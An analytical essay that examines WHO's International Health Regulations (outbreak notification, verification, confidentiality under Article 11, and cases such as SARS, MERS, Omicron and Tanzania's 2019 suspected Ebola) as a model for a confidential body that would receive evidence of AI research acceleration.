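# WHO outbreak notifications and emergency declarations as a model for warning about AI acceleration

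## What are the International Health Regulations, and why compare them with AI warnings?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding international rules on reporting and responding to health threats that may cross borders. They date from 1951, took their present form in 2005 and were amended in 2024. Governments report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health. WHO helps to assess the outbreaks and can declare an international emergency.

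Much of this information reaches WHO in confidence, which makes it hard for WHO to decide whether to warn other countries. Suppose a government reports a cluster of unexplained pneumonia deaths. Without a warning, other countries lose days or weeks in which they could have tested travellers and prepared their hospitals. But once warned, they may close their borders over an outbreak that turns out to be small, making the next government more reluctant to report a worrying cluster. Governments have reason to fear such losses. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, cite South Africa, which suffered economic and reputational losses after its scientists detected the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus.

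An international body that held confidential evidence about the pace of artificial intelligence research would face much the same choice, but no such body exists. WHO is a useful comparison because it has faced this choice many times, under written rules and with a public record of what followed.

### Who does what

Each country bound by the IHR, called a State Party, names a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at any hour and that sends the state's urgent messages to WHO. The most important messages here are notification, in which a state officially reports an event in its territory that may be an international emergency, and verification, in which a state answers WHO's questions about an event WHO has heard of from another source. Since the 2024 amendments, each state must also have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how its government carries out the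 rules. In China, the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration fills both roles.

The Director-General, the head of WHO, alone formally decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Before deciding, the Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee for advice. Its members are outside experts chosen for the particular event from a standing roster, and should include at least one nominated by the affected state. That state may also put its case to the committee, but cannot delay the meeting to do so.

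A PHEIC comes with temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states on matters such as screening travellers or keeping trade open. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Until 2025 the PHEIC was WHO's only formal alarm. Amendments adopted in 2024 added a higher one, the pandemic emergency, for a PHEIC that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and meets further criteria.

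WHO has little power to enforce the Regulations. It cannot send investigators into a country uninvited. Article 10 requires it to offer help, including with on-site assessments, but the government can refuse. WHO also cannot force a state to report an outbreak. A state that hides one breaks a binding rule, but the Regulations contain no fines or sanctions for this. Under Article 56, states that disagree over the rules must negotiate, and may then refer the dispute to the Director-General if they agree to. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have accepted it. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, which is a political body and not a court.

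The 2024 amendments did little to change this. They created a committee of all States Parties to help implement the rules, but the article establishing it makes it "non-adversarial, non-punitive". Berman and Sharma conclude from the negotiations that states can still agree on such matters if the subject is not too contentious and no state has to accept strict enforcement. The text of the amendments supports this conclusion. WHO's leverage comes from the information it holds and its limited freedom to share it under the conditions in Article 11.

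### SARS and the revision of 2005

The International Health Regulations began in 1951 as the International Sanitary Regulations, which combined many older quarantine treaties into one set of rules. They got their present name in a 1969 revision, according to KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.*, an explainer from an American health-policy organisation. The 1969 rules covered six diseases at first and by 1981 only three: cholera, plague and yellow fever. The list suited known infections but made no provision for new ones, and Ebola, which scientists identified in 1976, was never added.

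In 1995 the World Health Assembly asked for a thorough revision of the regulations, but the work went slowly until severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) made it urgent. SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an e-mail about a strange contagious disease in Guangdong. The next day, about three months after the first patients fell ill, the Chinese health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals held far more patients than the government admitted. By the time the outbreak ended in July, more than 8,000 people had fallen ill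 and 774 had died.

China's silence about SARS did enormous harm, but it does not appear to have broken the old Regulations, which required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Even for those diseases, the rules relied on official reports from the affected government, so WHO had no firm legal basis for acting on an e-mail or a doctor's testimony. WHO still issued a global alert in March 2003, largely on its own authority.

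The Assembly adopted the revised Regulations in May 2005, and they took effect on 15 June 2007. They dropped the closed list of diseases. Article 1 defines a disease as any illness or medical condition, whatever its origin or source, that causes or could cause significant harm to humans, and an event only has to create a potential for disease. These definitions cover much more than infections. Article 6 provides for cases that concern the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, so countries can have the same duty to report a release of radiation as a new virus.

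The revision also ended WHO's reliance on the affected government to report an outbreak. Article 9 allows WHO to consider reports from other sources, such as the press, doctors or laboratories, though it must ask the state concerned to verify them before it acts on them. The same article requires states, as far as practicable, to tell WHO about risks they find outside their own borders, such as when a sick traveller arrives from abroad. A government that doesn't report an outbreak therefore runs the risk that another country will, and that WHO will then ask about it. This use of outside reports is the change after SARS that matters most for the comparison with AI, because it works only where someone other than the government can see the outbreak.

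### Who is bound, and by which version

Unlike ordinary treaties, WHO regulations bind every member state automatically once the Assembly adopts them, except those that reject them or enter reservations before a deadline. This is how the rules came to cover nearly the whole world. According to WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*, they bind 196 countries, including all 194 that WHO counts as its members. Palestine joined in December 2025, bringing the total to 197.

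The parties to the Regulations are not all bound by the same text. After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes, and on 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted a much smaller package of amendments. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call it the most significant reform since the revision that followed SARS. Besides the pandemic emergency and the new national authorities, the package added equity and solidarity to the principles of the Regulations and created a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer states. In WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Director-General gave most states until 19 July 2025 to object. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 parties. The other 14 fell into three groups.

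| Position on 19 September 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| Rejected the 2024 amendments because domestic approval was still outstanding | Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Netherlands, Philippines |
| Rejected them without giving that reason | Argentina, Israel, Italy, United States |
| Had rejected an earlier change to the deadlines, and so had until 19 March 2026 to object; otherwise bound from 19 September 2026 | Iran, New Zealand, Slovakia |

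A state may withdraw its rejection at any time, so the first group should shrink as parliaments vote. Until then, the Director-General could declare a pandemic emergency when some states have never accepted that legal category. Those states remain bound by the older rules, including the duty to report.

The most pointed rejection came from the United States, where the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the State Department announced it on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) wrongly claims that the amended rules would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions worldwide. Article 1 defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice, and Article 3 affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also complained that the terms were vague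 and broad. This complaint has more merit, since even Berman and Sharma, who do not oppose the amendments, observe that the Regulations never define equity or solidarity.

In a separate step, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO itself on 20 January 2025. After a year's notice, the country left on 22 January 2026, according to HHS. The government recalled its staff, stopped taking part in WHO's committees and ended its funding, which had averaged about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million a year in voluntary contributions. WHO disputes that the exit is complete, because it holds that the United States must first pay the $278 million it owes for 2024 and 2025, according to *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, a report from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service.

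The debt matters legally because Congress made payment a condition of leaving when it authorised membership in 1948. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, says that the official treaty register still listed the United States as a party after the announced exit, and that the Director-General had found no general right to leave WHO. In practice, the country has left. *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, from the regional public health network EMPHNET, reports that the United States missed the Assembly for the first time in May 2026 and lost its vote for 2027 over unpaid dues. Argentina is also withdrawing, and the Assembly took note of its notice at the same meeting, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

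It is unclear whether the United States must still report dangerous outbreaks on its soil to WHO. In July 2025 it rejected only the 2024 amendments to the Regulations, which left the older text in force. The Regulations allow countries outside WHO to be parties, but they have no clause on a member that leaves. An AI warning body modelled on this system could face the same problem. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so a body that relied on reports from the US government could lose much of its evidence if the United States withdrew.

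### The evidence an AI body would hold

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI research and development: writing code, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. AI acceleration evidence is data, mostly held inside AI companies, on how far this has gone and whether progress is speeding up as a result. For example, a company could assign similar research tasks at random to staff who may use its newest internal system and to staff who may not. If a task takes ten days without the system and five with it, the speed-up on that task is twofold. But if the project also needs ten days of computing time that the system cannot shorten, the total falls from twenty days to fifteen, which makes the whole project only a third faster. A single figure from such a test could therefore cause needless alarm or false reassurance, so whoever receives it would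 need to know how the company measured it.

A confidential holder is a body that receives sensitive evidence under a promise of secrecy and must decide whether and when to warn others. WHO already does this for outbreaks. An AI counterpart would share its main difficulty, because those who know the most have reasons to withhold it. A company might fear losing its lead to rivals or attracting regulators, and a government might see the same evidence as a national secret. A holder that broke its promise too readily would probably receive worse evidence the next time.

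The comparison has limits. A virus puts people in hospital and eventually spreads by air travel, but a speed-up in AI research could stay inside one company's computers for months with few outward signs. Outside sources like those WHO has relied on since 2005 might therefore reveal little. An outbreak also starts in the territory of a state, which is responsible for it under the Regulations, whereas private firms hold the evidence on AI and are not parties to any similar agreement. Health ministries know roughly how to respond to a new pneumonia, but it is far less settled what a government should do if it learns that the pace of AI research has doubled.

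The health rules cannot simply be copied, so each part has to be considered separately: the duty to report, the promise of secrecy and its exceptions, the expert committee, the single official who decides, and the formal declaration of an emergency. We need to know whether each part worked under the strain of an outbreak, and whether it would still work if the secret information were a company's data on its own research.

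## What must a state report to WHO, and why might it hold back?

Article 6 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) requires a state to notify WHO of every event in its territory that may be a public health emergency of international concern. The state isn't supposed to wait until it is sure. It assesses the event using the decision instrument in Annex 2, a flow chart with examples of how to answer its questions. If the event meets the test, the National IHR Focal Point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and describe any health measures already in place. The state must then keep sending WHO laboratory results and counts of cases and deaths.

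### The test in Annex 2

A state must notify WHO of even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. States must always assess outbreaks of cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, but need not notify WHO of every outbreak. The same goes for diseases of special regional concern, such as dengue.

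States must also assess any other event that could matter to other countries, even if nobody knows the cause. The 2024 amendments specifically mention clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause (European Commission, *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). This description fits the first COVID-19 patients in Wuhan.

The assessment has four questions, and a state must notify WHO if the answer to any two is yes. Suppose seven people in a river port near a border develop severe pneumonia. Two of them die, and one of the sick is a nurse who treated the others. Tests for influenza and the known coronaviruses come back negative. None of the listed diseases fits, so the health ministry has to answer the four questions.

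| Question | What the ministry knows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | Two of seven patients died, and a nurse fell ill | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Tests found no known cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Ferries cross the border daily, but no case has appeared abroad | Arguable |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | The neighbouring country closed the crossing during an earlier outbreak | Probably yes |

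The first two answers are enough, so the ministry must notify WHO. But a reluctant official could answer differently on the same facts. If the two dead men were old and had heart disease, the official might call the impact limited. He or she might also blame the negative tests on poor samples and assume that the patients had ordinary influenza. That leaves at most one "yes". Under the flow chart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, the state then does not notify WHO for now and reassesses when it learns more. Annex 2 gives examples of what makes an event serious, such as infections among health workers, but sets no threshold for cases or deaths.

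In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues measured how much officials differ when they use the instrument. They sent ten short invented scenarios to 193 focal points, and 142 replied between November 2009 and January 2010. For each scenario, respondents answered the four questions and decided whether to notify. Seven outside experts did the same, and the researchers used the experts' answer as the standard wherever at least five agreed.

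The focal points were good at recognising events that WHO needed to know about but much worse at ruling out the rest. For the five events that the experts would have notified to WHO, between 76% and 91% of focal points agreed, depending on the event. For the four that the experts would not have notified, only 42% to 60% agreed. The experts themselves were divided on the last event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

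One scenario, a pneumonia that had killed health workers, closely resembled the river-port cluster. The focal points readily agreed that it was serious and unusual but disagreed about the risk of international spread. Haustein and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the examples in Annex 2, which emphasize the circumstances of an outbreak more than how contagious the disease is likely to be. About 64% of focal points also departed at least once from the rule that two "yes" answers require notification, which affected 15% of all decisions.

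Scenarios are easier to judge than real outbreaks, because all the facts arrive at once and there is no political pressure to delay. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues used real events instead. One investigator applied Annex 2 to 175 past outbreaks and other disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, that 46 of the events had been of international concern. Annex 2 had flagged 44 of these, but also 80 of the other 129. At that rate, a state that followed Annex 2 to the letter would send WHO nearly two unnecessary notifications for every useful one.

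That is acceptable for an early warning, because missing a new epidemic does far more harm than checking a false alarm. Edelstein and colleagues accept it too, as long as WHO doesn't receive too many notifications. So far, the greater worry has been too few notifications. Haustein and colleagues cite a 2009 WHO audit, which found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information. They suspect that weak surveillance, poor communication within governments, and politics contribute more to this than the instrument does.

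### When the clock starts

The 24-hour limit in Article 6 runs from the state's own assessment, not from the first case. Suppose the river port's hospital admits its first patient on 1 March. Its doctors connect the cases on 9 March, and the province tells the health ministry on 12 March. If the ministry takes two days to assess the cluster and one more to notify WHO, the notification arrives on 15 March, which is within the limit but two weeks after the first admission.

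The ministry could also wait until 2 April for a foreign laboratory to identify the virus, then call its own assessment complete, notify WHO the next morning, and still claim to have met the deadline. Article 6 is weak here because the government that must report also decides when the reporting period begins.

To prevent such delays, Annex 1 of the Regulations requires each state to be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* adds this to the 24 hours allowed for notification and describes the rule as a duty to report within 72 hours of detection. That reading is sensible, but Annex 1 lists the 48 hours among the capacities a state must maintain. A government that has the capacity could argue that one slow assessment is not a breach.

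*Updating the International Health Regulations* (Patel and George, 2021) describes a WHO consultation that found confusion among states about the time limits and about whether they need a laboratory diagnosis before notifying WHO. Waiting for a diagnosis would often use up all the time allowed. Patel and George consider both time limits unrealistic in most cases, and suggest that the Regulations should let organisations outside government play a larger part in detecting and reporting outbreaks.

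*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) asked focal points in late 2019, just before COVID-19, how long they usually took to notify WHO. Representatives of 121 focal points answered at least part of the survey. About 69% said they notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28% said they needed 48 to 72 hours. By their own account, then, more than a quarter usually missed the deadline. One likely reason is that many focal points can't act alone. Over 35% said that officials in other ministries or agencies had to clear their notifications.

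Other delays occur before a government has anything to decide. Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, examined 83 outbreaks in WHO's African region in 2024. The median time from the first illness to a patient's arrival at a health facility was four days, and for Marburg virus disease it was 18. Once a facility saw a case, health workers usually reported it to the authorities within a day, though for polio the median was 12 days. These figures cover reporting inside each country, not notification to WHO, but they show that a report can be late without a cover-up. Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, also found that in African outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, the time to detection fell while the time to notification rose.

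### Unusual events and doubtful ones

Article 7 requires a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may be an international emergency to give WHO all the relevant public health information, whatever the event's origin or source. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, read this as part of the general duty to notify. A government therefore could not justify staying silent about a dangerous infection by saying that it had escaped from a laboratory or been released on purpose.

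Article 8 covers events that don't require notification, especially those about which the state knows too little to complete Annex 2. The 2005 text provided that a state "may" keep WHO advised of such an event and consult it about health measures. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" and added that the state should do so in a timely manner. The river port's health ministry could therefore call WHO on 12 March about its seven unexplained cases and ask for help interpreting them, without declaring the cluster notifiable.

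The new wording makes it harder for a government to justify not consulting WHO, but it does not make consultation compulsory. The Regulations use "shall" for firm duties, as in Article 6, and the governments that amended Article 8 chose a weaker word. Consulting WHO would help most at the start of an outbreak, when the facts are still uncertain, but that is also when a government can most easily persuade itself that it has nothing to report.

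### When WHO hears from someone else

When WHO asks a state to verify an unofficial report, Article 9 lets WHO keep the source's identity secret only where it has good reason. Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request and to provide whatever public health information it has. This deadline runs from WHO's request, so a ministry cannot put it off by prolonging its own assessment.

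Under Article 9, other countries that find imported cases must also tell WHO, as far as practicable, within 24 hours of receiving the evidence. If the river port's virus reached a hospital across the border, the neighbouring government would have less room to delay than the one where the outbreak began.

States often miss the 24-hour deadline for answering WHO's verification requests. WHO sent 255 requests in 2025, and states answered only 61% of them in time, according to WHO figures summarised in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network. Ramakrishnan points out that WHO's report doesn't explain what happened to the other 100 or so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether most of those answers came a few hours late or never came. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health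 organisations, asked the 2026 World Health Assembly for the reasons behind the delays. If a state turns down WHO's offer of help, WHO may have grounds to inform other governments, subject to further conditions.

The unofficial channel also depends on people willing to speak. Davies (2017), in *Infectious Disease Outbreak Response*, uses two outbreaks to show how governments can silence them. In June 2012 Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian microbiologist at a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, could not identify the virus in a patient with severe respiratory disease. He sent one sample to the Saudi health ministry and another to a laboratory in the Netherlands, which found a new coronavirus that September. It causes what is now called Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS).

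Zaki told the Saudi government and ProMED on the same day. ProMED is a public e-mail service that sends outbreak reports to thousands of subscribers. He feared the government would be too slow to warn other countries before the pilgrimage to Mecca. His message helped doctors in Britain identify a patient with the same virus that month. The Saudi government had him dismissed and revoked his work visa, and he had to return to Egypt. In 2014, as cases rose, the health ministry warned health workers that they could go to prison for disclosing information about outbreaks.

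The Ebola outbreak in Guinea began in December 2013 but was not diagnosed until March 2014. The government then agreed to publish only laboratory-confirmed cases, which left out many suspected ones. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objected, and in May 2014 President Alpha Condé accused it of exaggerating the outbreak to raise money. An MSF epidemiologist later complained that WHO's representatives had been in the same room but had not reminded the government of its duty to warn people.

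Davies argues that Article 9 gives WHO a right to receive unofficial reports but gives nobody a right to send them. WHO cannot protect a doctor whose own government threatens prison, and keeping the doctor's name secret may not help if only a few people in one hospital could have known about the outbreak. *Is there a right to report a disease outbreak?* (2017), Davies's Oxford University Press blog post summarising the research, mentions people who lost their jobs, faced deportation or went to prison after reporting against their government's wishes. Article 9 may even make some governments more secretive, since it gives them a new reason to control what health workers say.

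Two outbreaks in countries with a record of repression can't show how common such pressure is. Davies also concedes that WHO had no easy choice in either case, because it needed the government's cooperation to work in the country, and a tougher line might not have changed the response. Still, the examples show a serious weakness in the rules, which is that reporting is most dangerous where governments hide outbreaks and WHO most needs independent reports.

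### What a state loses by reporting

Governments that hold back often fear how others will react. In the survey by Packer and colleagues, 53% of respondents said concern about how WHO would use their information, for instance by passing it to other countries, could affect how promptly they notified WHO. Some 45% named confidentiality, 40% damage to their country's public image, and 33% harm to tourism or trade. Only 5% admitted ever deciding against notifying WHO of a possible emergency, and one of them gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". Respondents may have underreported this, since WHO had commissioned the survey.

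South Africa's experience with the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus showed that such fears are reasonable. On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported the variant to WHO, after scientists there and in Botswana found it unusually early. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The European Union's members and the United States soon imposed restrictions too, just as southern Africa's summer tourist season began. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing South Africa for the quality of its science.

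The bans also came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch health officials later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, by which time the variant was spreading in both countries. South Africa had lost much of its holiday tourist season for reporting a variant that had already reached other countries. Another government that found a worrying variant could easily decide to let someone else report first.

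Trade bans did similar damage long before COVID-19. When cholera broke out in Peru in January 1991, the government reported it, as the old Regulations required. Several countries then stopped buying Peruvian seafood, and many tourists stayed away. A common estimate puts the loss at about $770 million.

The present Regulations do little to reduce these losses. Article 43 allows states to impose stricter measures than WHO recommends if they have a scientific basis and explain their reasons to WHO, and nobody has to compensate the country that reported. The fourth question in Annex 2 is whether restrictions are likely, so the prospect of restrictions is itself a reason to report. WHO needs to know about any event that could disrupt travel, but the prospect of a border closure also gives the government concerned its strongest reason to answer "no" to the other three questions.

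The best argument against hiding an outbreak is that the state also suffers once others discover it. Davies recounts that during SARS, WHO publicly rebuked China and stated in a travel advisory that many questions about the outbreak in Guangdong remained open. China therefore lost travellers anyway, along with much of its credibility, and in April 2003 it dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Saudi Arabia removed its health minister and his deputy in 2014 over allegations that they had not fully disclosed MERS cases. A hidden outbreak can also keep growing, and people who have come to distrust their government are less likely to follow its advice.

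This reply is sound, but only if governments expect to be found out. Suppose that reporting a cluster would cost a country $100 million in lost trade and tourism, and that being caught covering it up would cost $400 million. A government that cared only about these losses would stay silent if it thought the chance of exposure was below one in four. Many clusters also die out before anyone abroad notices. In the sample that Edelstein and colleagues studied, about three quarters of events never became an international concern, so an official who waits will often get away with it.

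Rules can encourage states to report by reducing the harm they suffer for reporting honestly or by making concealment more likely to be discovered. The 2005 revision relied mainly on discovery, through Article 9, which lets WHO consider reports from sources other than the state itself. An AI body could rely much less on such discovery, so it would have to put more effort into protecting those who report.

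## When may WHO pass on what a state told it in confidence?

Article 11 gives some protection to a government that fears the consequences of reporting an outbreak. Its four paragraphs cover what WHO must tell other states, what it must temporarily withhold, how it must consult the affected state, and when it may inform the public.

### Article 11, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, WHO must send all States Parties, as soon as possible and in confidence, the public health information they need to respond to a risk. The duty covers all such information WHO receives under Articles 5 to 10, including official notifications, press reports and messages from doctors.

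Paragraph 2 restricts this duty for information that states have reported officially, which includes notifications, consultations under Article 8 about doubtful events, and reports from other countries about imported cases. WHO may use this information to verify and assess an event and to offer help, but it must not make it "generally available" to other states unless the reporting state agrees or the event meets one of the conditions below. The examples are invented.

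| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The Director-General has declared a PHEIC | A new strain of influenza leads to a declaration |
| WHO has confirmed international spread | A laboratory abroad finds the same virus in a traveller |
| Control measures will probably fail because of the nature of the disease or its source | People pass on the virus before they feel ill |
| The state cannot carry out the necessary measures | Fighting has closed the hospitals in the affected province |
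| International traffic requires immediate control measures | Thousands of pilgrims are about to fly home from the affected city |

Only the first condition requires an emergency declaration. This matters because declarations are rare. *IHR Operational Processes* (Hamblion, 2023), a presentation for WHO, counts 4,861 acute public health events reported to WHO between 2007 and 2022, and seven PHEICs. If WHO had to wait for a declaration, it could have shared official reports on only about one event in 700. The 2024 amendments added "including a pandemic emergency" to the first condition, but this changes nothing because every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC.

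The other conditions leave room for argument. In the river port example from the previous section, the health ministry consults WHO on 12 March about seven unexplained cases of pneumonia. There is no PHEIC and no known case abroad. Nobody has identified the virus, so WHO would struggle to show that control measures will fail. It could argue that the port's hospital cannot cope, or that the daily ferries make immediate measures necessary, but the ministry could dispute both points. In the meantime, the country across the river might hear nothing. The word "generally" may allow WHO to warn a single neighbour privately, though the text doesn't settle this.

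Suppose a nurse at the hospital e-mails WHO before the ministry calls. Paragraph 2 does not mention unofficial reports, so its restriction does not apply to the e-mail. Article 9 still requires WHO to "attempt" to verify the report before acting on it, but the attempt need not succeed, so a ministry cannot block a warning by refusing to answer. WHO could then tell every State Party, in confidence, about the same seven patients.

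WHO has more freedom to share a nurse's e-mail than a ministry's report, and this difference gives governments a reason to report. A ministry that notifies WHO gains some control over who hears next. If it stays silent, WHO is free to pass on what other people have told it. It is unclear whether the same protection covers replies to WHO's verification requests. Paragraph 2 does not list Article 10, which governs those replies, but a reply can contain the same facts as a notification, so a state could reasonably claim that it is protected too.

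Paragraph 3 requires WHO to consult the affected state before making information available. The state has no veto, but the paragraph sets no time limit on the consultation. By contrast, when the Director-General and a government disagree about whether an event is a PHEIC, Article 12 gives them 48 hours to agree before the procedure continues without their agreement. A ministry that wanted to delay a warning under Article 11 could keep asking for corrections, and WHO would have to decide when it had consulted enough.

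Under paragraph 4, once WHO has released an official report to other states, it may also publish the information, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative and independent account. If a government has kept an outbreak out of the news, WHO cannot publish the official report, even after telling other governments, so the people living in the river port could be among the last to find out.

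### A private website and a public bulletin

WHO warns governments through the Event Information Site, a password-protected website for National IHR Focal Points. According to Hamblion, a typical notice describes the situation and the response so far, explains how the event compares with the criteria in the Regulations, and gives WHO's risk assessment and advice. Staff at WHO's headquarters, regional office and country office compile the notice, then send it to the affected state's focal point to check its accuracy. This check helps WHO avoid errors and meet its duty to consult, but it also gives a reluctant ministry a chance to delay.

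The public counterpart is Disease Outbreak News, a bulletin that WHO has published for more than 25 years. It contains much the same kinds of information, plus background on the disease. Between 10 and 50 people work on or clear each notice, so it is poorly suited to warnings that must go out within hours. WHO can use both outlets for the same event, as it did for COVID-19 in January 2020.

According to Hamblion's figures, in an average month WHO scans 60,000 pieces of information, finds about 1,000 relevant signals and identifies 35 new events from them. It posts about ten notices for governments and five for the public, so most new events seem to produce no notice. Many outbreaks pose no danger to other countries, so this isn't evidence of excessive secrecy, but it means much depends on the judgement of WHO's staff. WHO also carries out about five rapid risk assessments a month, which it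 does not publish.

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO (2016) issued a policy statement on sharing data in emergencies. At an earlier consultation, in September 2015, participants agreed that outbreak data belong to the country where they originate, but that countries should share them by default and have a right to opt out. In the statement, WHO committed itself to publishing official information, with personal details removed, whenever Article 11 allows it, although the Regulations only permit WHO to do so and do not require it.

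The statement's conditions are also looser than those in Article 11. Under the statement, evidence that a disease will spread abroad is enough, whereas Article 11 requires confirmed spread or specific reasons to expect that control will fail. The statement also allows WHO to publish as soon as it has told governments, on the assumption that an event becomes public knowledge in its earliest stages. That assumption is realistic for a suspected Ebola death in a large city, but much less so for a cluster in a remote province where officials have told doctors to keep quiet. A policy statement cannot amend the Regulations, so a government could still insist on the stricter wording.

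### When a state refuses help

Article 10 gives WHO another way to share information when a state does not accept its offer of help. The 2005 text of paragraph 4 allowed WHO to tell other states what it knew if the size of the risk justified this and WHO took into account the views of the state concerned. The paragraph refers to all the information available to WHO and does not repeat the conditions in Article 11, so it appears to cover official reports. A government that turns down help could therefore lose some of the confidentiality it gained by reporting.

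Under the 2024 amendments, WHO "should" share the information when the risk justifies it, whereas the earlier wording was "may", as the European Commission's marked-up text shows. As in Article 8, this falls short of a firm duty, but WHO now needs a reason not to share. It still judges whether the risk is large enough. The text also sets no deadline for the state's answer, so a ministry that keeps WHO waiting can claim that it hasn't refused.

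Some governments had wanted much more. WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) shows who proposed each change.

| Subject | Proposal | Proposed by | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unofficial reports | WHO need not seek verification before acting | United States | Not adopted |
| Offers of help | A state that has not accepted within 48 hours has refused | United States | Not adopted |
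| Sharing after a refusal | WHO "shall" share at once, without weighing the state's views | United States | "Should" share, after weighing them |
| Official reports | WHO shares them when a condition applies, where the old text forbids sharing until then | United States, Malaysia | Not adopted |
| New condition for sharing | WHO decides that other states need the information to assess their risk | United States, New Zealand, Malaysia | Not adopted |
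| The affected state | WHO informs it, and need not consult it | United States, New Zealand | Not adopted |
| The public | WHO must publish where it now may | United States, Malaysia | Not adopted |

The new condition would have changed the system most, because it would have let WHO release any official report that it thought other states needed. The remaining conditions would then hardly have mattered.

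Governments collectively rejected nearly all of this. The adopted text does not record their reasons, but a Review Committee of outside experts had already raised several objections, which appear beside the proposals in WHO's *Reference document*. The experts considered the 48-hour limit unrealistic, because a ministry may need approval from several levels of government before it can accept help. They thought that ignoring the state's views might speed up a warning but damage long-term trust. They also feared that WHO would spread false information if it stopped checking unofficial reports with the state concerned. They thought that many of the changes to Article 10, taken together, would make it punitive and discourage cooperation.

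The experts expressed this worry most clearly in their comments on Article 8. Japan had proposed requiring states to consult WHO within 72 hours about events they knew too little to assess. The experts replied that compulsory consultation might lead states to hide events they would otherwise have mentioned informally. They suggested saying that states "should" consult WHO, and the governments adopted that word.

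The experts were much more favourable to the proposals on Article 11, which they found generally consistent with the article's purpose. They noted without objection that sharing would become the norm. Governments kept the old rule anyway, which suggests some of them valued secrecy more than their advisers did. The United States had asked for the strongest disclosure rules, but in July 2025, under a different president, it rejected even the modest 2024 package.

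### Tanzania and suspected Ebola, 2019

By September 2019, an Ebola epidemic had killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, across a lake from Tanzania. On 8 September, a woman with symptoms like those of Ebola died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. WHO's *Cases of Undiagnosed Febrile Illness* (2019), a Disease Outbreak News notice, gives a dated account of what happened next.

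On 10 September, WHO heard about the death from unofficial sources and immediately asked the government to verify it. The next day it heard, again unofficially, that the national laboratory had found Ebola in the woman's sample. By 12 September it knew of two more suspected patients, one of whom later tested negative. Tanzania did not answer WHO's requests for details. WHO rated the risk as very high for Tanzania, high for the region and low for the world. It rated Tanzania's risk as very high partly because the woman had travelled widely in the country.

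WHO told other governments much more than it told the public. It gave them the available information and its own questions and concerns through the Event Information Site. On 12 September, WHO (2019) announced on its public website that it was looking into a rumour about a death from an unknown illness.

On 14 September Tanzania replied that it had no confirmed case of Ebola. It said two suspected patients had tested negative, but did not suggest what else might have made them ill. Two days later it told WHO that it was not considering a second test at an outside reference laboratory. WHO passed the denial on to governments and the public on 18 September. The following day WHO heard that someone who had been in contact with the dead woman was in hospital, and Tanzania denied this too. On 21 September WHO published the full account, which set out its requests and listed the clinical and laboratory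 information it still lacked.

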